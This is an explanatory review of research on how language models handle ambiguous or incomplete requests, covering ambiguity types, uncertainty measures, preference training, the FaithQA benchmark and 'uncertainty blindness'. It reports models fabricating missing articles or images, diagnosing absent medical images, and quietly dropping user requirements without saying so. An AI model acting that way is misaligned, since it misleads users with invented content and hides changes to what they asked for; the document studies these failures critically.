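# Why Language Models Answer Ambiguous Requests with Confidence, and Whether Asking for Clarification Helps

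## What makes a request ambiguous and how a model is trained to answer it

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers, because of its wording or a missing detail. "Who is the highest paid football player?" is ambiguous because "football" means soccer in most of the world and American football in the United States. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often pick one reading and answer as if the user had stated it.

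In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) put the football question to three assistants in May 2024. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, at around €200 million a year each. Claude 3 Sonnet also answered about soccer, but gave 2023 figures and put Kylian Mbappé first, at €72 million. Gemini named Joe Burrow, a quarterback in the American National Football League (NFL), at $55 million. None asked which sport the user meant.

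A model can respond to a request like this in four ways. It can guess, answering under one reading without comment. It can answer under one reading and state the assumption ("assuming you mean American football..."). It can answer every reading and label each one. Or it can ask the user a clarifying question before answering. In practice, guessing and stating an assumption can be hard to tell apart. Gemini's answer contained the words "in the NFL", and Claude's had "(soccer)" after "football", so an attentive reader could tell which sport each was about, but nothing in either answer indicated that the request had another reading.

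Answering every reading of a request helps only if each answer is labeled with the reading it belongs to. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has an example that lists Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire without these labels. People do not fully agree on when a list is better than a clarifying question. For *AQuA* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions about images, crowdworkers chose between answering directly, listing all plausible targets and asking for clarification. They agreed almost perfectly on which cases deserve a direct answer, but when an image had three or four plausible targets, some preferred the list and others the question.

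In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?". They then gave the stripped questions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Of the 710 replies, 239 asked for the missing detail or declined to answer, and 27 answered but named the assumption or noted the gap. The other 444 (63%) answered, and a text search found no such note in them. However, the instructions to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from asking questions, and some of the stripped questions still narrowed the answer down a good deal.

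### How common ambiguous questions are

Much of the research on ambiguity uses one dataset, AmbigQA. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) built it by taking 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paying crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When a worker found several, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible. "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" looks clear but has more than one plausible answer, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. In the portions of the dataset that two workers and a checker went through, 51% and 56% of questions had more than one answer. In the portion that only one worker covered, 47% did, presumably because one person misses more.

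The "over half" figure calls for some caution because the workers often disagreed. When Min and colleagues compared two workers' answers to the same questions, the overlap score was 60.8 out of 100. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, tested how well several off-the-shelf language models detect underspecified questions. They left AmbigQA out of the main test set because its workers disagreed and because a worker with Wikipedia open finds distinctions that few users would think of. The best model flagged between 16% (TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions) and 53% (FRAMES) of the questions in four other collections as underspecified, though it had been right on only 71% to 77% of the questions with known labels. All of these are short factual questions, so they give little idea of how often a request to draft a letter or fix a program is ambiguous.

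Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sorted AmbigQA's ambiguous questions into six kinds, plus a residual category.

| Kind | Example | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 production |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
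| Meaning | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A literal translation or the cultural symbol |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The American or the British broadcast |

A question can have more than one kind of ambiguity. The football question falls under meaning and arguably also under place, since a user's country is the best clue to what "football" means.

Scope is the most doubtful of the six. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test, under which a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this test because Tbilisi and Atlanta are the capitals of different Georgias. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, since Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct at once, and asking "do you mean the city or the country?" would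 waste the user's time. The researchers used this test to reclassify 206 AmbigQA questions as unambiguous. The First World War example in the table also looks doubtful, since a battle on the Western Front was also a battle in Europe.

### Not knowing what is meant and not knowing the answer

"Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has two good answers, as Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?*: Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model with both facts still cannot tell which answer the user wants. This is intent uncertainty. If the question specifies the 1967 animated film, only one reading is left, but a model may lack the name, which is knowledge uncertainty. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, call intent uncertainty "data uncertainty" and knowledge uncertainty "model uncertainty". A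 model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer reliably and those it cannot.

The remedies differ because the user has the missing information in one case but not in the other. Only the user knows which film they had in mind, so searching won't help. The user who asked the 1967 question didn't know the answer, so asking them for clarification is useless. The model should instead search for the name or, without a search tool, say "I don't know". *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on the same division. The model asks for clarification when the input is unclear, declines to answer when its knowledge is unreliable, and otherwise answers.

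Baan and colleagues' experiments also show that removing uncertainty about what a question means can leave uncertainty about its answer. They tested six models on AmbigQA questions as users had typed them, then again with each ambiguous question rewritten to state the intended reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59.1% correct to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only improved from 33.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-8B most likely lacked the facts for the other readings, though a model can also favour the most familiar reading so strongly that it ignores the rewrite.

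A model's knowledge boundary also affects how ambiguous a question is for it. A model that has learned only the 2016 cast has only one answer to the snake question. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the readings a question allows from those a given model can answer, and they find that larger models can answer more of these readings. A model with one film's cast could still ask which film the user means, but if the user replied "the 1967 one", it would have to say that it did not have the answer.

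### Putting a number on the uncertainty

Uncertainty about what a user means can be written as a probability distribution over possible readings of the request. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assume that the user has one intent from a list of candidates and that the model does not see which one. In their setup, each informative reply from the user moves probability towards the candidates that fit it. If a question about "the contestant" could refer to a man or a woman, the reply "the man" makes the readings with a male contestant more probable.

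Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. With $p_i$ as the probability of reading $i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. Suppose soccer and American football are equally likely. Each contributes $-0.5 \times \log_2 0.5 = 0.5$, so the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two readings can have and also the most that a single yes-or-no reply can settle. Suppose instead that the user has been discussing the Champions League and soccer stands at 95%. Then soccer contributes $0.95 \times 0.074 \approx 0.07$ and American football $0.05 \times 4.32 \approx 0.22$, for a total of about 0.29 bits. A guess at the likelier reading is wrong half the time in the even case and one time in twenty in the lopsided one. Entropy takes no account of how much a wrong guess would cost the user.

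The model isn't given these probabilities, so they must be estimated. One method, Intent-Sim, has a language model simulate users' replies to a clarifying question and computes the entropy over the intents behind them. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tests it, among other strategies, on GPT-5.4. Measuring entropy over answers instead of intents can make a clear request look ambiguous. "How should I organize my desk?" produces widely varied answers, and so high entropy, but Lee and colleagues note that it has one reading and that the suggestions are all compatible.

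An estimate of 95% is of little use unless it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy. About 70% of the answers a model gives at 70% confidence should be right. Likewise, if a model assigns 95% to the soccer reading across many requests, about 95% of those users should mean soccer. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is right 55% of the time and always reports 55% confidence is well calibrated but not very useful. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports poor calibration in five models given medical questions. Their confidence often stayed high when their accuracy dropped or when the case lacked the information needed to decide it.

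Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Researchers measure it with coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Either measure can mislead on its own, because a model that declines every difficult question will have a very low selective risk. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, who count a clarifying question as a form of abstention, coverage fell from 98.3% on the complete questions to 66.3% on the stripped ones, but selective risk still rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

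### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining on a very large collection of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. The model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text and has absorbed many facts. But at this stage it does not reliably answer questions, and may well follow a question with more questions, as if continuing a list of exam questions.

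Developers fine-tune the model on requests paired with good replies, written by people or by another model. They continue the same next-token training on these pairs, and the model learns to give the kinds of replies the examples contain, including clarifying questions if there are any.

Preference training then adjusts the model towards the replies that people rank higher. In the usual procedure, annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next message. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a conversation and a reply and outputs a score $r$. It is trained so that the probability of people preferring reply A to reply B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The reward model can then score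 the language model's replies in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

Annotators in this procedure judge the next message without seeing how the user would respond to it. Zhang and colleagues used one reward model trained on more than 3.8 million of these single-turn preferences. They suspect that judging messages this way favours direct answers over questions.

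Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but skips the separate reward model. For a conversation $h$ with a preferred reply $r_p$ and a rejected reply $r_r$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_p|h)}{\pi_{ref}(r_p|h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r_r|h)}{\pi_{ref}(r_r|h)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. The formula doesn't include the reason a reply was preferred, so if DPO is given pairs in which the clarifying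 question is the preferred reply, it makes clarifying questions more likely.

Reinforcement learning needs no human ranking when a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, the program gives each attempt a reward (in the simplest version, 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise), and the algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more probable. Developers can add other rules to the program. Ren and colleagues rewrote maths problems and rewarded a model more for correctly reporting that a problem lacked information or was beyond the model's ability than for making up an answer.

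## Intent hallucination: answering a request the user did not make

A model can misjudge what a user wants even when the request has only one reasonable reading. It may leave out one of the request's conditions or respond to something the user never asked for. Hao, Yu and You (2025) call this intent hallucination in *Beyond Facts* and count it as an error even if everything in the reply is true. The more familiar factual hallucination is a plausible but false statement.

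Hao and colleagues treat a request as a set of constraints, each a short statement of one thing the reply must do. A request for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world has at least four constraints: the people must be explorers, be Spanish and have sailed around the world, and there must be three of them. If $C(q)$ is the set of constraints in a request $q$, a faithful model bases its reply only on $C(q)$. In intent hallucination, the reply fits a different set, $\hat{C}(q)$, in which a constraint is missing, altered or added.

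Intent hallucination can happen through omission, where the model ignores part of the request, or misinterpretation, where it responds to something that isn't in the request. "Invention" would be a clearer name for misinterpretation, since the examples mostly involve made-up material rather than misread words.

Both main examples come from GPT-4o. A user asks for three Spanish explorers who have circumnavigated the globe, and the model lists Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Another user asks for a summary of an article but doesn't include it, and the model writes a summary anyway.

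The Magellan example is not a clear case of intent hallucination. "Spanish explorer" can mean someone born in Spain or someone who sailed for Spain, so GPT-4o may have chosen a reading rather than dropped a condition. Magellan also died in the Philippines in 1521, and Juan Sebastián Elcano brought the ship home, so on the usual account Magellan did not complete the circumnavigation, and listing him was a factual error. A better example is a second version of the request, for three European explorers who had sailed around the world before the 18th century, excluding anyone born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o offered Magellan again, with the words "Although originally from Portugal", even though the request excluded him on any reading.

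### Scoring a reply constraint by constraint

Hao and colleagues measure intent hallucination with a number from 0 to 10, the Constraint Score. In their main results GPT-4o does the scoring, in these steps:

1. It checks whether the request comes with everything it needs, such as the article for a summary. If something is missing, it stops and asks for it.
2. It picks out the subject, the action and the context.
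3. It writes out the constraints and sorts them into three groups. Locations, times, subjects and actions are mandatory, qualifiers and quantities are important, and everything else, including exclusions, is optional.
4. It decides for each constraint, yes or no, whether the reply satisfies it.

The score is then the weight of the satisfied constraints as a share of the total weight, times ten:

$$CS = 10 \times \frac{3m_s + 2i_s + o_s}{3m + 2i + o}$$

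Here $m$, $i$ and $o$ are the numbers of mandatory, important and optional constraints, and the subscript $s$ marks those that the reply satisfies. Hao and colleagues say in the paper's appendix that they chose the weights of 3, 2 and 1 "intuitively". They treat a score of 9 or more as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial satisfaction, and anything lower as suggesting a major intent hallucination.

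One plausible breakdown of the request that rules out England and Portugal has four mandatory constraints (explorers, European, circumnavigated the globe, before the 18th century), one important constraint (three names) and one optional constraint (the excluded birthplaces). The total weight is $4 \times 3 + 2 + 1 = 15$. If the reply includes Magellan and the scorer accepts everything except his birthplace, the satisfied weight is 14 and the score is $10 \times 14/15 \approx 9.3$, which counts as strong adherence. If the scorer instead classifies the birthplace constraint as a location, it becomes mandatory, the total weight rises to 17 and the score falls to about 8.2.

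A clear case of omission can therefore score in the top band. Hao and colleagues report the share of replies with a perfect 10 as well, which is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on the weights. The formula also doesn't penalise additions, so a reply that satisfies every constraint the user set, plus one the user didn't, still gets a 10. The scorer can catch a made-up article only because it first checks for missing material.

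To compare the Constraint Score with human judgement, five paid students graded 1,000 replies, half to fact questions and half to creative writing tasks. In a simpler baseline method, GPT-4o directly rated how well each reply addressed the request, from 1 to 10. Measured against the students' grades, the Constraint Score had a mean squared error of 0.50 and the baseline had 4.72, or typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points. The Constraint Score was on average about half a point higher than the students' grades.

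However, the students also broke each request into constraints, sorted them into the same three groups and applied the same formula. So the comparison is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do, but much weaker evidence that the rubric measures what users care about. The sample left out requests with a missing input, which make up three quarters of the dataset.

### Results on FaithQA

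That dataset, FaithQA, has 20,068 problems. For the fact questions, a language model wrote a question with several conditions around each of 3,000 concepts from Wikidata, a database of the things Wikipedia covers. The stories and poems combine constraints from a list of 40, such as a fixed number of words per line. All the other problems use news reports and lack one of the texts they refer to. Some require the model being tested to judge how well a response answers a question given an article, but omit the question, the response or the article. Others require an analysis of three articles but include only two. The model should point out the gap and ask for the missing text, or decline.

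Hao and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 on 150 problems from each category and difficulty level. The percentages below are the shares of replies with a perfect score.

| Task | Problems | GPT-4o | Range across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact questions | 3,000 | 49% | 20% to 57% |
| Stories | 1,000 | 38% | 8% to 38% |
| Poems | 1,000 | 40% | 7% to 60% |
| Evaluating a response, one input missing | 3,210 | 9% | 7% to 29% |
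| Relating three articles, one missing | 5,929 | 12% | 7% to 22% |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 5,929 | 6% | 4% to 11% |

The figures for the evaluation task are uncertain because two tables seem to disagree. An appendix table seems to break down the same task by missing input, since its columns fit the evaluation task, although its caption names the article analysis. Averaged over those columns, GPT-4o scores about 25% and Mistral 7B, a small open model, about 2%, but the main table gives 9% and 23%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 29% in both. Whichever table is right, no model handled the missing input properly much more than a third of the time.

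GPT-4o did well in 45% of cases when the response was missing, but in only 20% when the article was missing and 10% when the question was missing. There is nothing to evaluate without a response, but if only the question is missing, the model can switch to a similar task without saying so. In one published example, it praised the response as a clear summary of the article when the request was to judge it as an answer.

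### Whether more constraints mean more omissions

Hao and colleagues conclude that the share of perfect replies consistently falls as constraints are added, but their own table shows exceptions. The fact questions cover three topics, each with an easy set (up to four constraints) and a hard set (more than four), which gives 21 comparisons across the seven models. The share falls from the easy set to the hard set in 16 comparisons and rises in five. GPT-4o improves from 42% to 53% on technology, and Llama 3 70B from 48% to 66% on culture. With 150 questions per set, the 11-point rise could be chance, but the 18-point rise is hard to explain that way.

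The hard fact questions are longer than the easy ones, but they also cover less familiar concepts. A model may therefore fail them mainly because it lacks the facts, rather than because of the extra constraints.

The stories are better evidence, since writing them requires no obscure facts. GPT-4o's share of perfect stories fell from 53% with up to four constraints to 22% with more. Some of this drop would occur even if GPT-4o were just as likely to satisfy each constraint. A model that satisfies each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy all four constraints 66% of the time, but all eight only 43% of the time. But the average Constraint Score, which gives partial credit, also fell, from 8.4 to 7.6, so GPT-4o was also missing a larger share of the constraints (by weight).

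Newer models show the same pattern with more constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models and found that success falls roughly multiplicatively as constraints are added, with reliable performance ending at five or six. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested five models on sets of 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost every reply broke at least one. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model that kept each rule 95% of the time would keep all 80 in fewer than 2% of replies.

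The kind of constraint matters at least as much as the number. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads many constraints over several turns of a conversation. Models satisfied only 37.5% of the individual constraints that a program can verify, such as rules about format, though frontier models come close to full marks on older single-turn tests. They satisfied 90.6% of requirements such as keeping a persona or staying within a topic, which resemble what users routinely ask for. FaithQA's poem requests also favour artificial constraints, such as lines of exactly seven words whose final letters follow a pattern. Failures on such constraints probably have more to do with how models handle letters and word counts than with misjudging what someone wants.

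*LIFT* (2026) compares the frontier model GPT-5.5 with the much smaller GPT-5 nano on long documents whose sections each have their own constraints. When the number of constraints per section stays the same, adding constraints elsewhere in the document barely affects frontier models, while small models keep getting worse. When a current frontier model drops a constraint, the cause is therefore more likely to be the number of constraints on that section than the length of the request.

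When a user's conditions can't all be met, the model has to drop one, and it matters whether the user finds out. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 recent models three times on each of 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with another model playing the user. GPT and Claude models, apart from some of the smaller versions, generally explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. These results are a more useful guide to omission in 2026 than the FaithQA percentages, because the tasks follow categories of real use. However, a language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 84% of the cases used to check it.

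### Inventing what is missing

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tests the closest recent parallel to the missing article, a missing image. It uses questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to general scenes, with the images removed. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, without mentioning that the image was missing. Most models reached 90% to 100% when the prompt also contained instructions typical of benchmark tests. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

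The models invented details as specific as licence plate numbers and expiry dates. In one experiment, Gemini 3 Pro received 200 requests to describe and diagnose each of several kinds of medical image, but no images were included. It often answered that the image was normal or gave no diagnosis, but diagnoses of disease were more common overall, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore still get an alarming diagnosis.

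By contrast, *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) found that models rarely invented details in a narrow task. Ten small models turned 716 plain-language requests about running software into measurable targets, such as processor use below 40%. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B added that the software should run at the "edge" of the network, which the request had not mentioned. But when the prompt included worked examples and the models reasoned before answering, the best ones invented a value or requirement in only about 1% of cases. This shows that small models can avoid the error, but the rate doesn't carry over to chatbots, because an open conversation leaves much more room for invention than a task with a fixed output format.

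Failing to notice the gap can't fully explain why models carry on. Hao and colleagues point to replies in which GPT-4o mentions the fact that disqualifies its answer, as with Magellan's Portuguese origin. When a user asked for festivals celebrated only in England, GPT-4o named Midsummer "Despite being widely celebrated in Scandinavia and Baltic States". They take this as a sign that models know when they are omitting something, and suspect that models have trouble passing over famous names.

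Writing order could explain those two replies, since a model writes from left to right and has already given the name by the time it gets to the caveat. But in an example from *EvOrderBench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell the order of events from video frames, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking first states that no frame shows the second action. It then answers that the first action happened first, although the prompt forbids ordering an action that no frame shows. So detecting missing information and acting on it are at least partly separate abilities, and better detection alone may not be enough to make models ask.

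### Neighbouring kinds of error

Intent hallucination is easy to confuse with other errors that look the same from the outside, as a fluent reply that doesn't help.

| Error | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual hallucination | The user asks who voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book*, and the model names Scarlett Johansson | The request is clear and the answer is false |
| Accepting a false premise | The user asks who the king of France is, and the model gives a name | The user believes something false and the model goes along with it |
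| Omission | The user rules out people born in Portugal, and the model lists Magellan | The model drops a condition that the user stated |
| Misinterpretation | The user forgets to attach an article, and the model summarises one | The model makes up material that the user did not supply |
| Intent jump | A form asks for a film's "initial exhibition" date without defining it, and the model enters one date | The request leaves a point open and the model treats it as settled |

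Factual and intent hallucination can occur in the same reply, and in FaithQA they often did. Hao and colleagues reported what share of the imperfect replies to fact questions were factually accurate. These results contradict the conclusion they draw from them, that fact-checking works less well on larger models, whose remaining errors are mostly about intent. On the easy culture questions, 81.7% of GPT-4o mini's imperfect replies were factually accurate, compared with 54.9% of GPT-4o's. By the paper's definition, a fact-check would therefore catch about 45% of GPT-4o's imperfect replies but only 18% of GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o has the lower share of factually accurate replies in all six sets of questions. The column reporting these shares may be mislabeled.

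The distinction still holds despite this. For most of the seven models, the check found no false statement in most of the imperfect replies, so fact-checking would not have caught them. However, the check covered more than factual accuracy, because its instructions also told GPT-4o to look for required information that the reply had left out.

Accepting a false premise is closer to misinterpretation than it looks. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses the king of France to illustrate a false presupposition, something a question wrongly takes for granted. A request to summarise "the following article" also contains a false presupposition when no article is included. A model needs outside knowledge to recognise that France has no king, but it can tell from the conversation alone that the article is missing.

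Asadi and colleagues make a related distinction between ordinary hallucinations and mirages. An ordinary hallucination adds unsupported details to an otherwise sound task, as when a model invents a citation for an essay. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself and bases the rest of the conversation on it.

*General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "intent jump" as part of its argument against training models on a single reward score. An intent jump occurs when the probability is spread over several possible intents and the model answers assertively anyway. In the paper's example, a film had a festival premiere, a cinema run, a virtual cinema event and a streaming release. Gemini 2.5 Flash entered the date of the virtual event, 15 November 2022, in a form, reasoning that this was the first chance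 to watch the film at home. The date is real and the reasoning is sensible, but the form never specified which of the four events counted.

Bao and colleagues discuss the jump under the heading of intent hallucination, but it doesn't fit neatly into Hao and colleagues' definition, which compares the model's constraints with a single correct set of constraints for the request. An ambiguous request has one set for each reading. A model that picks one of these sets hasn't dropped any stated condition, and it may have picked what the user meant.

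The Constraint Score also fails to detect when an answer relies on a reading the user did not intend. A scorer would extract constraints such as "a football player" and "the highest paid" from "Who is the highest paid football player?" Cristiano Ronaldo satisfies both if "football" means soccer, and Joe Burrow satisfied both in 2024 if it means American football. Either answer could get a perfect 10, whichever sport the user had in mind.

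### What follows for ambiguous requests

Of FaithQA's 20,068 problems, 15,068 have an input missing, and most of the others are complicated but meant to be clear. Because the benchmark was not designed around ambiguity, its failure rates don't measure how often models guess at ambiguous requests.

The FaithQA results are still relevant in a limited way. When an article is missing, a model can summarize it correctly only by luck, so the case for asking is about as strong as it can be. A model that answers anyway seems unlikely to ask when a guess has an even chance of being right, as with the two kinds of football. But a model may simply overlook the gap in a FaithQA problem because the surrounding news reports are long, while "football" is easy to see in a seven-word question. Models that overlooked a missing article might be better at noticing a word with two meanings, or worse, since nothing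 is visibly absent.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, on requests with details left out and no warning that anything was missing. Some replies did not acknowledge the gap, some stated an assumption, and some asked for the missing details. Even when an agent acknowledged that the request was ambiguous, it usually proceeded on an assumption. GPT-5.4 with search tools was among the systems that stated assumptions more often. So the newer systems also tend to proceed without asking, but they more often state their assumptions, which FaithQA's scoring would not have credited.

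### Defaults, stated assumptions and unsettled intents

Taken literally, Hao and colleagues' definition makes almost every useful reply a hallucination. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe usually doesn't say how many people it is for, and the model writes one for four. This adds a constraint, but few users would object, because four is a reasonable number and the quantities are easy to change. A travel plan that assumes a car also adds a constraint, but Song and colleagues use it as an example of real harm, since a user who relies on public transport might book a hotel before realizing that the plan requires a car. The two cases differ in how many users the default would be wrong for and how much the mistake would harm them. The definition includes neither factor, so it should be limited to unrequested details that change the answer in a way the user could reasonably reject.

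Researchers disagree about whether a model has failed if it states the assumption it is making. FaithQA treats this as a failure. When GPT-4o announced that it was making up a hypothetical third article and then analysed it, Hao and colleagues counted this as misinterpretation, though an "intentional" kind. Asadi and colleagues take the opposite view and don't count a reply as a mirage if it acknowledges an assumption or a hypothetical scenario. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) is strict like FaithQA. One of its tasks has an agent send a message to an email address "mentioned during our phone call this morning", which the agent has no way of knowing. An agent passes if it refuses because the address is missing, and fails if it writes a plan with a placeholder for the address.

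Much of this disagreement goes away once we check whether the request had already settled the point. The user who excluded people born in Portugal gains nothing from a note that Magellan was Portuguese, because they have already said they don't want him. With the football question, "assuming you mean soccer" lets the user see the guess and correct it in one line. The placeholder is an intermediate case. It does no harm in a draft that the user will read before sending, and may be more convenient than a question, but an agent about to act on its own plan needs the address.

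Stating an assumption doesn't make it a good one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that reports with stated assumptions were not reliably better than those without, and could be worse. This may be because agents state their assumptions mainly when a request is badly unclear, which is also when their guesses are more often wrong. The comparison would then make stating assumptions look harmful even if it isn't.

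The definition is hardest to apply when a user doesn't yet know what they want. Srikanth and colleagues draw on the work of Robert Taylor (1962) in library science, who described a question as starting with a vague dissatisfaction, then becoming a description in the person's mind, then a properly formed question, and finally a version adapted to whoever will answer it. People can ask at any of these stages. Someone who asks at the first stage has no complete set of constraints for a model to follow or violate.

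Srikanth and colleagues studied 500 exchanges from the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions in which the asker had replied to an answer. They chose 400 of these because the answer seemed to have missed the point. In one, a person asked whether chiropractors are considered doctors. The answer discussed schooling and honorary titles, but the asker then explained that they wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines. Another person asked why the TI-84 calculator is still so "huge" after 20 years, meaning its physical size, and got an explanation of its popularity in schools.

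The person who asked the calculator question seems to have had a fixed intent, since they objected at once that the answer was "not at all" what they meant. The chiropractor question is less clear. The asker may have had prescriptions in mind from the start, in which case the answer missed their intent and a clarifying question could have uncovered it. Or they may have worked out what they wanted only after reading about schooling and titles. In that case there was no definite intent to uncover, and the imperfect first answer may have helped them form the question.

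## Uncertainty blindness: three ways a model fails to show what it does not know

A model that guesses which kind of football a user means doesn't know what the user meant, and a model that makes up a date doesn't know the date, but both give a confident answer they can't support. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this uncertainty blindness in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, a revised version of the paper that introduced the intent jump. The term covers one-shot answers given when the request leaves out details, the user's intent is unclear, or the model lacks the facts.

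Bao and colleagues want a model to ask for clarification or hold back only when the missing information would change what a responsible reply would be. By that standard, a model can answer a request for a pancake recipe for four without asking a question first.

Several models sometimes recognize what they don't know and ask for clarification. Bao and colleagues therefore went too far in a summary of the paper's first version, where they made the stronger claim that models "cannot recognize knowledge boundaries or seek clarification". The interesting question is where models go wrong when they fail to do these things.

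### A pilot with hidden difficulties

Bao and colleagues built a small test to show that ordinary scoring overlooks these failures. Five PhD researchers wrote 50 outlines of situations in which a quick answer would be a mistake. Language models turned the outlines into realistic work requests, and the researchers screened the results down to 91 prompts. Two goals conflict in 34 of them, such as speed and patient privacy, groups of people legitimately disagree in 38, and only 19 are about ambiguity.

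One of the 19 asks for an email telling customers when a dashboard will "go live". The timeline has separate dates for the end of the beta test, technical access and the public launch. A good reply asks which date to use or leaves a placeholder.

Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered all 91 prompts, giving 364 replies. A language model judged 13.7% of the replies to have recognised the difficulty and handled it well, and another 13.5% to have noticed something but missed an important step.

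Just over a fifth of the prompts test ambiguity, so the 13.7% is not a failure rate for ambiguous requests. The judge was also least reliable on ambiguity. Three researchers labeled 50 of the replies, and the judge's labels matched their majority on 84.0% overall but on only 71.4% (10 of 14) of the replies to ambiguous prompts. The researchers were unanimous on all 14. Most of the mismatches arose because the judge accepted a definite answer with a caveat where the researchers wanted a question or no answer. The automatic labels therefore probably make the models look better at handling ambiguity than they were.

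Bao and colleagues call the pilot a demonstration and warn against using it to rank models or to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They wrote the prompts to concentrate failures and discarded some candidates as too obvious. Every prompt also has a hidden difficulty, so the pilot can't show whether a model that did well would ask needless questions when a request has none.

### The Google Bard example

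The paper's main example of uncertainty blindness is an error by Google Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini. In a promotional demonstration in February 2023, a user asked about the achievements of the James Webb Space Telescope. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost over $100 billion in market value in a day, and Bao and colleagues attribute the loss to this error.

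The request was not ambiguous, since any true achievement would have answered it. A clarifying question would have been useless because the user could not have told Bard which telescope came first, but a search would probably have caught the mistake. If the example shows any uncertainty, it is knowledge uncertainty.

Bao and colleagues write that Bard failed to recognise that its training data might be incomplete, but their evidence is the wrong answer, which doesn't show whether Bard had any signal of doubt to act on. Bard may have assigned the false claim a high probability, or it may have had some internal sign of doubt that didn't appear in its answer. One of the pilot's prompts, the film form with the undefined "initial exhibition" date, is a much better example of unclear intent.

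The two cases look alike to a user, and "uncertainty blindness" covers both. Inside the system, three different things can go wrong. A model may fail to detect that anything is missing. It may detect a problem but mistake its source, for example by calling a clear question vague when it lacks the fact needed to answer. Or it may detect the uncertainty and answer without showing it.

### Failing to detect uncertainty

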